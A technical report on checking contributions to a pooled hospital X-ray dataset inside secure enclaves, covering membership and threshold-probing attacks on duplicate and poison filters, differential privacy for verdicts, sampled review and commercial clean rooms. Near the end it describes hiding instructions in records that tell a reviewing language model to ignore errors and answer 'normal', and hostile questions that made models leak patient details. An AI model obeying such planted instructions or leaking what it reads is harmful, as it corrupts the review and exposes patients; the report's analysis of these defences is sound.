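Scores help an attacker more than yes-or-no answers do. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning competitions in which teams see how their predictions score on a hidden test set. In their attack, a team submits sets of random guesses for a two-way label, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the vote's score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), though its accuracy on new data is no better than chance. The attack can still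 work when scores are rounded to the nearest 1/√n, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

A contributor who sees held-out scores could do something similar, choosing films that suit the held-out set without improving the model.

### Learning about a patient through duplicate removal

Suppose a former patient of hospital C took her X-ray with her when she moved, and C wants to know whether another hospital in the pool now treats her. C includes its own copy of the X-ray in its contribution. If the enclave reports that the X-ray duplicates one from another contributor, C learns that another hospital now treats her.

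C may be able to find out even if the enclave reports nothing and only releases the trained model. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed how, using public data outside an enclave. In hospital terms, the attack works like this:

1. C submits its copy of the film with a deliberately wrong label.
2. The filter looks for identical images, ignores their labels and deletes every copy it finds.
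3. If another hospital submitted the same film, both copies disappear. If not, C's copy stays and the network learns its wrong label.
4. C shows the film to the finished model. Low confidence in the wrong label suggests that the filter deleted C's copy, so another hospital must have submitted the film.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on 250 images from CIFAR-10, using a random half of the dataset as training data. The attacker could query the model but not see its parameters, and trained other models for comparison. The table gives the share of training images that the attack detected when it wrongly reported 0.1% of the images that were not in the training data.

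| Duplicate removal | Images the attacker added per target | Present images detected |
|---|---|---|
| None (best earlier attack) | 8 | 30.5% |
| Delete all copies | 1 | 99.6% |
| Keep one exact copy | 1 | 45.6% |
| Keep one of several near-copies | 8 | 96.0% |

Keeping one copy weakens the simple attack because the mislabelled image survives half the time. The attacker gets around this with eight altered images that each resemble the target more than they resemble one another. If the filter counts images as duplicates at a similarity of 0.9, each altered image can have a similarity of 0.9 to the target and only 0.9² = 0.81 to the other seven. All eight then survive unless the target is present, in which case it links them into one group and the filter keeps a single image.

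Poison filters can leak in the same way. In another test, Debenedetti and colleagues used activation clustering with a size limit of 11 and added ten copies of a target image, so that the target, if present, would bring the group to the limit. A group of ten proved that the target was absent. A larger group was weaker evidence that it was present, because other images sometimes joined the copies. Only 70% of the attacker's claims that a target was present were right.

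A filter can also reveal whether a whole organisation takes part. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of participants whose updates look alike. Debenedetti and colleagues added a participant whose photographs showed the same person as the target's, then checked whether the model learned from them. They correctly determined whether the target was present in 85% of cases, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who didn't exploit the filter.

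The attacks on duplicate removal need only the finished model's answers, so an enclave would not prevent them. Removing duplicates separately within each contribution would stop them, because C can't place copies among A's films. But the enclave would then miss duplicates when two hospitals contribute the same film.

### A filter can break a privacy guarantee

The usual calculation of ε for differentially private training starts from the data that reach the training code. It assumes that adding or removing one patient's film changes one training record, which may be false if a filter runs first.

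Debenedetti and colleagues put 256 near-copies of one CIFAR-10 image into the training data. With the original present, the filter removed nearly all of them, and without it they stayed. A single record therefore changed about 256 records in the filtered dataset. The researchers then trained with differential privacy and used the attack's success rate to estimate the smallest ε that could be correct for the whole system:

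| ε calculated for training alone | ε for filter and training together |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | At least 17 |
| 3 | At least 22 |

One record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 1,800 at ε = 7.5. The training code was correct, but the privacy calculation left out the filter. The hospitals would have to include the privacy loss from every check whose result affects training, and that loss is hard to bound when one film can determine whether many others are kept.

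Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated records more readily and the privacy guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of copies.

### One bit, a score or a list of films

The more detailed an output is, the more it can disclose. For hospital E's 20,000 films, the limits are:

| Output | Most it can convey | Use to a poisoner |
|---|---|---|
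| Accept or reject | 1 bit | Shows whether one design passed |
| Score from 0 to 1 with three decimals | About 10 bits | Shows how far the design is from the limit |
| Which of eight checks failed | 8 bits | Shows which check to evade |
| Which 200 films the filter flagged | About 1,600 bits | Can show the limit after one submission |

The last row is the most dangerous because each film becomes a separate test. E can draw squares at 200 levels of brightness, submit them together, and see at which level the flags begin. Letting outsiders preview the films would disclose far more.

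However, counting bits doesn't measure harm to a patient, because one bit is enough to reveal that a particular woman's film is in the pool. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a short output does not guarantee differential privacy, which forbids revealing even a few bits about any one person.

Evidence from data selection suggests that how much an output reveals depends on the type of calculation as well as the output's length. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use a private dataset to decide which of 12.8 million public images to train on. One method scored each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image. Attackers who saw only which images it had selected could identify every private image that had influenced the scores. An attack through the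 finished model, which required planting images in the public collection, detected up to 21.4% of the private images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In a medical collection, 98% of the private images left no trace in the scores because they were not the nearest match for any public image. A second method averaged over the whole private set, and its scores leaked almost nothing when that set was large, though small sets remained vulnerable. A blind check that averages over many films should likewise leak less than one that depends on a film's nearest neighbour. The comparison is loose because a list of selected images contains millions of answers, while a verdict on a contribution contains only one.

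### Error messages

An honest hospital needs to know why its data was rejected. If hospital B has swapped the day and month in its dates, a message naming the column would let it fix the problem in minutes. But the same kind of message from a poison filter would show E what to change to get past it.

The hospitals can separate the two cases by what each message depends on. A date check uses only B's records and a published rule, so sending B the full list of failed rows reveals nothing about anyone else. An outlier test uses the other hospitals' films, and a trigger test may use a secret list of patterns. For these two tests, the enclave should return as little as possible, although the pool's rules may give a rejected hospital the right to know why.

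The other hospitals should see less than B does. A public message that 31 of B's patients are recorded as over 100 years old gives them information about B's patients, even though B learns nothing from it.

### Commitment, limits and delay

The enclave can require every hospital to commit to its data, by registering a salted hash of its dataset, before the enclave announces any verdict. The enclave then accepts only data that match the hashes. This prevents E from adjusting its films after a rejection and resubmitting them to the same pool, but it also prevents B from correcting its dates unless the pool lets contributors run the format checks before committing. E can still use what it learned in the next pool. Debenedetti and colleagues note that if a developer reuses a duplicate filter, an attacker can find its threshold once and exploit it in later training runs.

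A pool that allows resubmission can cap the number of attempts. With three attempts, E can narrow the brightness limit only to within 1/8, but it may still get close enough by practising on public X-rays or by sharing answers with an ally that has its own attempts. The cap also forces out honest hospitals that need a fourth correction.

If the enclave withholds its verdicts until every contribution is in, E can't use one verdict to choose its next test. If E could submit ten test contributions at once, spaced evenly, it would learn the brightness limit only to within 1/11 instead of 1/1,024. But nobody could begin repairs until the slowest hospital had uploaded its films. The enclave could reveal even less by announcing only whether the whole pool passed or failed. That would hide which hospital caused a failure, but the others wouldn't know which one to exclude.

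Random thresholds offer limited protection. If the enclave draws a new brightness limit between 0.45 and 0.55 for each submission, E can always pass by using 0.44, while an honest hospital at 0.50 passes or fails by chance. Debenedetti and colleagues reject random thresholds as a defence for duplicate removal because their attack still works when the attacker's guess of the threshold is off by about 2%.

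### A verdict that is sometimes false

Differential privacy requires carefully calibrated randomness. The simplest method for a yes-or-no answer is randomised response. The enclave gives the true verdict with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite verdict otherwise. At ε = 1, this is 2.718/3.718 = 73.1%, so about 27% of verdicts are wrong. No change in the data can alter the probability of either answer by more than a factor of e.

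| ε | Wrong verdicts | Chance that five sound hospitals all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 4% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 21% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

A poisoned contribution that the filter caught would also pass 27% of the time at ε = 1. If E could request the verdict repeatedly, it could remove the noise by majority vote. The enclave can store its first answer and repeat it for an identical dataset, but changing one pixel makes the dataset new. The enclave therefore also has to count verdicts, because their ε values add up.

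Randomised response is this inaccurate because it protects a whole contribution. Even if E replaced all 20,000 films, the odds of each answer would barely change. Protecting a single film requires much less noise. Suppose the enclave checks each film against a fixed rule and rejects a contribution with more than 200 suspicious films. Changing one film changes the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the enclave adds random noise with an average size of 1 film before comparing the count with the limit. The noise exceeds 5 films less than 1% of the time, so it rarely changes the verdict unless the count is close to 200.

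If the enclave used the same method to protect the whole contribution, it would have to hide a change of up to 20,000 in the count. The noise would average 20,000 films, far more than the limit of 200. Hiding the whole contribution also conflicts with the purpose of the verdict, because it hides whether E's data are poor, whereas protecting one record hides only whether a particular patient is in the data.

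The calculation that allows less noise also requires that each film affect only its own flag. In a spectral or duplicate filter, one film can change the flags on many others, so the noise must increase accordingly.

Wahdany and colleagues tested noise of this kind on their nearest-image method, with 1,000 private images. Without noise, the attack detected 98.4% of the private images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With noise, it detected 5.4% at ε = 100 and 1.1% at ε = 10, the latter about what guessing would achieve. Even weak formal guarantees can therefore stop a particular attack, although a better attack might still succeed.

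### Many verdicts from one reference set

Suppose a hospital adds a new batch to the pool every week. The enclave tests the resulting model on the same 5,000 held-out films each time and rejects the batch if the model makes more than 250 errors. Every verdict reveals a little about the held-out patients, and after a few hundred weeks the privacy losses could add up until the privacy guarantee is useless.

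The sparse vector technique avoids most of this loss when rejections are rare. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) gives the basic version:

1. Add random noise to the limit of 250 and keep the result secret.
2. For each batch, count the errors and add fresh noise.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy limit, accept the batch and go on to the next.
4. If it reaches the limit, reject the batch and stop.

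The enclave can announce any number of acceptances for one fixed ε. At ε = 1, noise averaging 2 errors on the limit and 4 on each count is enough, since one held-out film changes a count by at most 1. After a rejection, the enclave can start again with new noise, but this adds to the privacy loss. According to *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, the number of records needed grows roughly with √c · log m for m checks and c rejections. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 only doubles log m. Because only rejections add to the privacy loss, a contributor could send bad batches on purpose until the enclave runs out of rejections.

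The technique is easy to get wrong. In *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) showed that versions whose designers claimed the privacy loss didn't depend on the number of positive answers do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. It is also a mistake to publish a rejected batch's error count with the same noise the enclave used to test that batch. As *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) explains, the published count reveals something about the secret noisy limit, so acceptances then add to the privacy loss.

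Repeated testing also makes the test less reliable. Dwork and colleagues showed this with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes. The labels were random too, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined them into a classifier, and measured an accuracy of over 63% on the held-out set.

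Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, applies the sparse vector technique to this problem. It compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training figure. If not, the analyst sees the held-out figure with noise added, and Thresholdout deducts one from a fixed budget. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only about as fast as the square of that size. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result with a tolerance of four percentage points and less noise than the proof requires.

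For yes-or-no checks, Dwork and colleagues propose SparseValidate, which limits the number of failures without adding noise. If the enclave gives 100 verdicts and stops after two rejections, there are at most

1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051

possible sequences of answers, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ without the limit. A contributor can't fit its data closely to the held-out set with so little feedback. This protects the accuracy of the test but doesn't guarantee the patients' privacy.

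Blum and Hardt's Ladder suits contributors who are trying to improve a score. It reports a new score only if it beats the contributor's previous best by a set margin. Suppose E's best error rate is 10% and the margin is one percentage point. A new version with 9.4% errors is still reported as 10%, while one with 8.7% is reported as 9%, because the Ladder also rounds. The largest error in the reported best scores grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, which rises much more slowly with k than the √(k/n) error of an ordinary leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 submissions from a real competition through a version that sets its own margin, the ranking hardly changed.

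The drawback for the hospitals is that a real gain of 0.4 points would look like no progress. If the Ladder keeps a separate best score for each team, it also assumes that each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows about in proportion to the number of accounts, so a contributor with ten accounts could raise the number of held-out films needed about tenfold. Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout would stop E's backdoor, because it leaves held-out accuracy almost unchanged.

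### Outliers and differential privacy

A more basic objection to private verdicts is that an outlier test should give a different answer when the pool contains one very unusual film, but differential privacy requires that one film make almost no difference to the answer.

The conflict is easy to quantify. Suppose a test raises a false alarm in 1% of pools that don't contain the unusual film. At ε = 1, it can detect the film in at most

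1% × e ≈ 2.7%

of pools that do. To detect it 90% of the time, ε must be at least ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5.

The limit loosens quickly for groups. For k similar films it is 1% × e^(kε), which at ε = 1 exceeds 100% once k reaches 5. E's 200 planted films and hospital B's 300 films from a portable machine are therefore numerous enough for a private test to report, provided the underlying filter can find them. The objection mainly concerns single records, such as one badly corrupted film or a patient with a very rare condition.

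Proposed relaxations of differential privacy give up part of the guarantee. One keeps it for ordinary records, and for records that would become ordinary if a few similar ones were added, but drops it for clear outliers. This allows an accurate test, but the patient with the rare condition loses protection, even though her film may be the easiest to recognise.

The enclave could instead send each flag only to the film's owner, as with suspected label errors. It would then need noise only to protect the other hospitals' records, which helped determine what counts as unusual, and it could give those hospitals a noisy count. Dealing with E's planted films would still be left to E. Debenedetti and colleagues list enforcing differential privacy in systems with anomaly detectors as an open problem.

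Removing the most exposed records beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. When Wahdany and colleagues removed the private images most vulnerable to their attack on the nearest-image method, others became vulnerable in their place.

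## Letting people review a sample or a summary

A short verdict protects patients, but it doesn't tell the hospitals what is wrong with a contribution. To find out, the hospitals could relax the pool's terms and let people see part of the data, or something computed from it. The main options, from most to least revealing, are:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Faults a reviewer could see |
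|---|---|---|---|
| Locked workspace | All records, unaltered | The reviewer's notes, after a check | Wrong labels, visible triggers, unrelated images |
| Random sample | All records | A few hundred unaltered records and a signed proof of the draw | The same faults, if the sample contains them |
| Redacted records | All records or a sample | The records without names, dates and places | Wrong labels and garbled text, unless redaction hides them |
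| Synthetic records | All records, to train a generator | Invented records that resemble them | Faults that affect a large share of the data |
| Private summaries | All records | Counts and averages with noise added | Wrong units, missing values, odd distributions |

### A reviewer in a locked workspace

In a locked workspace, an approved reviewer can open any record but can't take it away. The five hospitals might choose a radiologist they all trust. She would use a viewer that runs inside the enclave and sends encrypted images to a supervised terminal with no printer, clipboard or internet access. Only her notes would leave the room, after a second person had read them. She could still memorise an image or photograph the screen, so the hospitals would depend on her honesty and on the supervision.

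This recovers most of what a blind check loses. She could look at all 1,198 films that the filter flagged in the earlier example in about 22 hours, at the ImageNet experts' pace of 67 seconds each, and restore the 998 sound ones.

The viewing tool has to be part of the attested code. Attestation covers the software present when the enclave starts, so it would be nearly worthless if the tool let a reviewer run any command afterwards. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, note that Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running software in enclaves, disables such access in its production settings.

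### Why the enclave must draw the sample

Reviewing a random sample exposes far fewer patients, but it works only if the draw is fair. If hospital E chose the films, it would send clean ones. Even with an unbiased random-number program, E could still cheat if it could pick the seed, the number that determines the draw. About 1 in 20 random samples of 299 films contains none of the planted ones, so E would need to try only about 20 seeds to find a clean sample.

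The enclave can prevent this in four steps:

1. E uploads its films and commits to them with a hash.
2. Each of the other hospitals then sends the enclave one secret random number.
3. The enclave combines these numbers with the hash to make the seed, and uses it to choose the films.
4. It signs the dataset hash, the seed and the list of chosen positions, and releases those films to the reviewer.

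E can't predict the sample as long as one of the other hospitals keeps its number secret. Restarting the enclave with the same numbers gives the same sample, so E gains nothing from asking the machine's operator to try again. E also can't leave the planted films off the list, because the enclave holds the whole contribution. The draw adds almost no time. PraaS sampled 5 million hashes and signed the result in less than a quarter of a second.

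### How many records to draw

If a share p of the records is bad, the chance that n random draws include at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the sample size must be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Bad records | Share | Draws needed | Reading time at 67 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of E's 20,000 films | 1% | 299 | 5.6 hours |
| The same 200 in the whole pool | 0.2% | 1,497 | 28 hours |
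| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 56 hours |
| 250 of 10 million documents | 0.0025% | About 120,000 | 2,200 hours |

The last row uses the number of documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues tested. A reader working full time would need more than a year to find one of them.

A sample with no bad films doesn't prove that the whole contribution is free of them. If none of 299 randomly drawn films is bad, the hospitals can be 95% confident that less than 1% of E's films are bad, but that could still mean as many as 199 bad films.

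Sampling works much better with a filter. About one in six of the 1,198 flagged films is planted, so 17 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The enclave should also draw some unflagged films, or the reviewer will never see what the filter missed. However, flagged films are more likely to show unusual patients, who may be easier to recognise.

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every bad record. If she recognises only half of them, she needs 598 draws instead of 299. If the poison is clean-label, she may recognise none, and even a much larger sample would look normal to her.

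### Redacted records

Software can remove names, dates and places before a reviewer sees a record. Bing and colleagues tested automatic redaction on 5,000 samples from OntoNotes, a public collection of annotated text. The software found 95.6% of the sensitive items overall, but only 86% of the time expressions. If 299 radiology reports contained ten identifying details each, a tool with the same overall success rate would miss about 130 of those details. The tool might do better or worse on medical text.

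Redaction can also remove the evidence. Some X-rays have the patient's name in a corner of the image, and blanking all four corners would erase E's white square as well. The reviewer would still see pneumonia labeled "normal", but she might take it for a clerical error.

### Synthetic records

A reviewer can look at synthetic records from a generator trained on the hidden data instead of the real records. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues used this method to find software bugs. They trained the generators with differential privacy, using public data and simulated federated learning rather than an enclave.

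For text, they took posts by about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and added a fault that joined the first two words of some sentences. A model with a fixed vocabulary treats a joined pair as an unknown word, so they trained a generator on the unknown words alone. Without the fault, the generator's most probable words were programming terms such as "regex". When 10% of sentences had the fault, seven of the top ten were joined pairs such as "i have" and "i am", which would show an engineer the cause. When only 1% of sentences had it, none of the top 20 were joined pairs.

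The privacy level was ε = 9.22 for each user. This is a weak guarantee, because e^9.22 is about 10,000. Training several generators on the same data weakens it further.

For the image test, Augenstein and colleagues imagined a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques, with a faulty update that swapped light and dark on half of the phones. They trained one generator on users whose writing the app read well and another on users whose writing it read badly. Each generator learned to produce images that a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, would classify as real. Only the discriminator used real images, so adding noise to its updates protected the generator too.

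Comparing images from the two generators made the swap obvious. The ε values reported for the generators, 2.38 and 1.48, are projections for an app with 2 million users. The simulation had 3,400 users and an ε of about 10 million, which offers no meaningful protection. The hospitals' 100,000 patients fall between these two cases.

*Generating Higher-Fidelity Synthetic Datasets with Privacy Guarantees* (2020) applied the same idea to a subtler fault, wrongly rotated pictures of digits and clothing.

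Much of the newer work concerns text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) is a practical guide to private synthetic data, and *SynBench* (2025) is a benchmark for private text generation. *InvisibleInk* (2025) is meant to produce such text with less computation, while *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) combines private examples with public language models. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) is closest to the pooled setting because it covers texts held by several parties. It uses embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning.

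A common way to make synthetic data is to train a language model on the private texts, limiting each text's influence and adding noise to every update, and then have the model generate new texts. Another method, private evolution, uses a public model to generate candidates, without training on the private data. The software matches each private record to the candidate it most resembles and adds noise to the number of matches for each candidate. It then keeps the candidates with the highest counts and uses the public model to generate variations on them. Researchers have used private evolution for both images and text.

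Private evolution would probably miss E's planted films. A public model asked for normal chest X-rays is unlikely to generate one with pneumonia and a white square, so the planted films' votes would go to the closest ordinary films it generated.

### Why synthesis loses rare records

Synthetic data made with strong privacy obscures individual records by design, so a reviewer can't rely on it to find one corrupted or very unusual record. The same limit keeps a private outlier test from reliably reporting one unusual film.

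The guarantee is much looser for E's 200 planted films, but their effect may still be lost in training. If every film has the same maximum influence, 200 films in 100,000 contribute about 0.2% of an average update, and the noise can easily hide that. Augenstein and colleagues call faults that affect only a small amount of data an open problem. Image generators also tend to produce a few common types of picture and rarely produce others.

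Even a perfect generator would not reduce the number of films the reviewer has to look at. About 1% of the films it generated for E would have the white square, so she would still have to look at 299 generated films.

Training the generator only on suspicious films would raise that share to one in six, as Augenstein and colleagues did with users whose writing the app often misread. But the same amount of noise protects a smaller group less. In Augenstein and colleagues' projections, ε was 1.48 for 1.25 million users and 2.38 for 250,000. The filter in the hospital example flagged 1,198 films, probably far too few to train a useful generator with a low ε.

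### Private summaries

A noisy summary can reveal a small group better than synthetic records can, if someone asks for the right summary. In the earlier example of falsified ages, E's data had about 220 patients aged 100, where about 20 would be normal. At ε = 1, the enclave can publish the count for every age with noise that changes each count by about 1 on average, so the falsified ages would stand out.

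The white square is harder to find this way. A chart of corner brightness would have 200 extra films at the bright end, but thousands of films without the square could fall in the same range, because radiographers often place a bright "L" or "R" near the edge of a film to mark the patient's side. An analyst would have to notice this and try another measure, such as the shape of the bright area, but a fixed list of summaries doesn't allow that.

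### Exploring hidden data with INTCC

INTCC lets an analyst ask such follow-up questions without opening any records. Bing and colleagues split the enclave software into two parts. The analyst writes Python code in a controller, which can't read the data. A separate runtime holds the data and does the calculations, and attestation covers the runtime's code.

When the analyst loads E's films, the controller receives only a handle, a random identifier that reveals nothing about the films. Her code can use the handle like an ordinary table. If she asks for the brightness of every film's top-left corner, the controller forwards the request to the runtime, which computes and keeps the answer, and she gets another handle.

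The runtime labels each item with one of five levels. Raw data gets the highest level, the next three mark data that still needs redaction, averaging or noise, and only items at the lowest level may leave. A result takes the highest level among its inputs, and only approved functions can lower that level. To see the brightness chart, the analyst would have to pass it through functions that group the films and add noise. The runtime blocks network connections and ordinary file output, so she can't send the data out another way.

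The runtime also records every operation and puts a hash of this record in the attestation report. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that lets the hospitals check, without seeing the record or the analyst's code, that she followed the rules.

Bing and colleagues ran the system on an AMD server with an H100 GPU, using public data. Three data-analysis tools took 6.3% to 16.6% longer than in an undivided enclave, and language-model fine-tuning took less than 5% longer. The zero-knowledge proof took about nine seconds per job, which would be inconvenient if the hospitals wanted one after every question.

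In one test, the analyst needed to know how long most of the texts were in a set of 2,000 news articles. The noisy 90th percentile was 1,556 tokens, close to the true 1,539, and would have led to the same training setting. The runtime also blocked every attempt in the tests to print raw data, save it or send it over the network.

The control depends on how well the approved functions work. The runtime lets a text leave once the redaction tool has processed it, even if the tool missed a name. INTCC also doesn't stop code from leaking data through hidden signals, such as running for longer when a certain patient is in the data. Every noisy answer weakens privacy a little, so the hospitals would need to limit how many questions an analyst may ask.

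### A language model as the reviewer

A language model inside the enclave could read every record and return only a short answer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the parties agree on a model, a prompt and limits on what may go in and come out. In one example, a regulator and a company let a model inspect the company's systems and answer only "YES" or "NO" to whether the company stores private data unsafely. The model must keep no information between reviews and be good enough at the task.

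The second condition failed in their own test. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether neighbouring points in 1,000 small graphs all had different colours, and it was right 35% of the time. Its approvals were usually correct (83%), but it approved only 14% of the valid colourings. Ordinary code does this check perfectly, and the model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would review medical reports.

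In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a system for reviewing private source code. An outside party asks questions, and a model reads the files and answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80. That is too little to copy a program, but enough to reveal whether a particular patient is in a dataset.

Rowstron tested the reviewer on public code for 21 research papers. Whenever he paired code with the wrong paper, the reviewer correctly concluded that the code did not implement it. The reviewer also gave five unexpected answers about whether code matched its own paper or produced that paper's results, but these seemed correct when Rowstron looked into them.

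It was less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. Changing the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of 63 changed. A hospital rejected because of such an answer could reasonably object that another run might have accepted it.

The experiment also wasn't sealed. Rowstron emulated the enclave and sent the files to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an outside service.

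*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports results for three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, running in a real enclave, an Intel virtual machine with an H100. Their answers to questions about documents scored 0.62 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. The models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to read a record, so reading 100,000 radiology reports one at a time would take 53 to 89 hours. Processing eight requests together cut the fastest model's time to about a quarter of a second per record, or roughly seven hours for all 100,000.

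These models wrote free text, which could leak what they had read. Hostile questions made the unprotected models reveal personal details in 59% to 100% of answers. Extra training and a second model that checked and rewrote the answers reduced this to 1% to 3%. However, the tests counted only details that an automatic detector had marked beforehand. The same model also checked the answers and judged the leaks, so it may have missed the same leaks both times. Restricting the reviewer to a few fixed answers avoids most of this risk.

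### Instructions hidden in the records

A contributor can hide instructions to the reviewing model in the data. Someone at hospital E could add a line to each planted film's report telling the model to ignore errors and answer "normal". A model that reads images might also follow instructions written on the film. Restricting the output limits what the model can reveal, but doesn't stop it from giving the wrong answer.

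Rowstron concludes that keeping such instructions out isn't feasible, because the reviewer has to read the raw files. His system instead records everything the model reads in a chain of hashes that the data owner must sign. The chain can prove an attack afterwards, but the detailed log is encrypted with the data owner's key. E would be the data owner in the pool, so the hospitals would need a rule that lets an investigator open the log without E's help.

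The enclave can limit the damage by restarting the model for each report and using ordinary code to count the answers, so that an instruction in one report can't affect the answer for another. E could still put an instruction in all 200 reports, so the hospitals should test the model beforehand on open reports with similar instructions and measure how often it follows them.

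## What deployed clean rooms check

PraaS, INTCC and similar systems are research prototypes. Hospitals that want to pool data now would more likely rent a data clean room, a commercial service in which several organisations combine their data and run only the computations they have agreed to. Most public information about how these services check data comes from the vendors' manuals, which contain claims rather than test results.

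### Enclaves and access rules

Some services called clean rooms don't use enclaves. Instead, the provider's software enforces rules on who may run which computation and what results may leave. These rules stop the hospitals from seeing one another's records, but the hospitals have to trust the provider's staff not to look. In an enclave-based clean room, the hardware is meant to keep the provider out too, and each hospital can verify the code through attestation before releasing its key.

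Decentriq offers clean rooms for data analysis and for advertising, and states in its glossary that all processing happens in an enclave. The advertising product runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft names the hardware as Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. According to Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms Preview*, the company's own service runs on confidential containers and is suitable for developing AI models as well as analysing data. Microsoft says participants release their keys only after the environment has verified that the expected code is running.

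Databricks, a data-analysis company, calls its clean rooms "no-trust" because all collaborators have equal privileges and must approve a notebook (a file of code) before anyone can run it. This protects the collaborators from one another but doesn't by itself protect them from Databricks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also relies on rules, letting a custom model use a table only if the rule attached to that table allows it. Neither company mentions enclaves when describing these controls, though either may still use them.

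A range rule catches the same impossible ages whether or not the clean room uses an enclave, but without one the provider might be able to see whose ages they are.

### One upload to Decentriq

Decentriq documents its data checks in the most detail. Suppose hospital A creates a Decentriq clean room for the pool's patient tables. As Decentriq's *Creating an Advanced Analytics DCR* (data clean room) describes, A lists the columns each table must have, chooses a data type for each column and decides whether its cells may be empty. A can also require unique values, for example in a column of patient numbers. Decentriq's Python library adds an option to set a numeric range, so A can limit ages to between 0 and 120.

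Hospital B then uploads its table of 20,000 patients, in which 12 ages read "unknown" and three read 999. Decentriq's *Upload a table dataset* describes what happens next:

1. B selects a CSV or Excel file and matches its columns to the ones A defined. By default, the software matches them in order of appearance.
2. The software compares every value with the required type and reports 12 failed values. B's staff can point at a cell to see what is wrong with it.
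3. B has to deal with all 12 before it can upload anything. The software can repair some errors automatically, for example by putting email addresses in lower case, but it can't guess an age. B can drop the 12 rows, or correct its file and start again.
4. The software encrypts the table on B's computer and uploads it.
5. The enclave validates the table again. The three ages of 999 are whole numbers, so they passed the type check, but they break the range rule. B receives an error report.

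Decentriq also has a setting that makes the enclave drop invalid rows automatically, but it is off by default in this kind of clean room. In an older version, described in Decentriq's *Python SDK*, a failed upload stopped with the message "Validation of dataset failed! Reason:" followed by the error. That version ran validation as a separate computation, so a user could start it without gaining access to the resulting table. A user could skip validation at upload, but later database queries still read the table through the same check.

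The procedure suits honest mistakes because B's staff correct most of them on their own computer, where they can see which patients they are about to drop. It misses wrong values that have the right type and fall within the limits. If B's file lists weight before height and A's schema lists height first, the default matching records a patient who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg as 70 cm tall and weighing 170 kg. Both numbers could pass a range check that allows for children. Recomputing the BMI would expose the swap by giving 347, but the hospitals would have to write that rule themselves.

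The built-in rules also have no list of permitted words, so a text label column would accept "PNA" for pneumonia. The hospitals could avoid this by coding the labels as 0 and 1 and setting the permitted range to 0–1.

X-ray images get less checking than the table. Decentriq handles them as raw files. According to an older copy of its upload instructions, raw files are not validated and become available immediately. Hospital E's planted X-rays would enter unchecked, and so would unrelated photographs from a free-rider.

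### Checks the hospitals would have to write

Participants can add their own code in Python, R or SQL. Decentriq's *Creating a DCR* lists scikit-learn among the available Python libraries. Scikit-learn includes k-means and singular value decomposition, the main calculations in activation clustering and spectral signatures, so the hospitals could build either filter. They would first have to train a network on the films. Training on the enclave's CPU would be slow, so it would be worth asking whether the enclave can use a GPU.

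The permission system allows a blind check. One computation could read the films and produce suspicion scores, and a second could turn those scores into "accept" or "reject". A participant needs permission only for the computation whose result it retrieves, so the model owner could receive the verdict but not the scores. The hospitals could also keep a list of suspected triggers secret by having a neutral body upload it as a separate dataset.

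This arrangement doesn't limit the second computation to returning one word. Decentriq's example Python script, which is only meant to show how the commands work, copies its whole input file to the output. A hospital that approved such a script would hand over its data. A script's creator can also give it internet access, either to listed sites or to any site. Every participant can see that setting, and the platform records each site the script contacts.

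Decentriq offers a preview function that caps how many bytes another party may read from a result. At one byte per pixel, a film of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 50 kilobytes, so a cap of about 15 megabytes would allow the earlier review sample of 299 films. The cap doesn't determine which films are read, so the hospitals would still need code that draws them at random.

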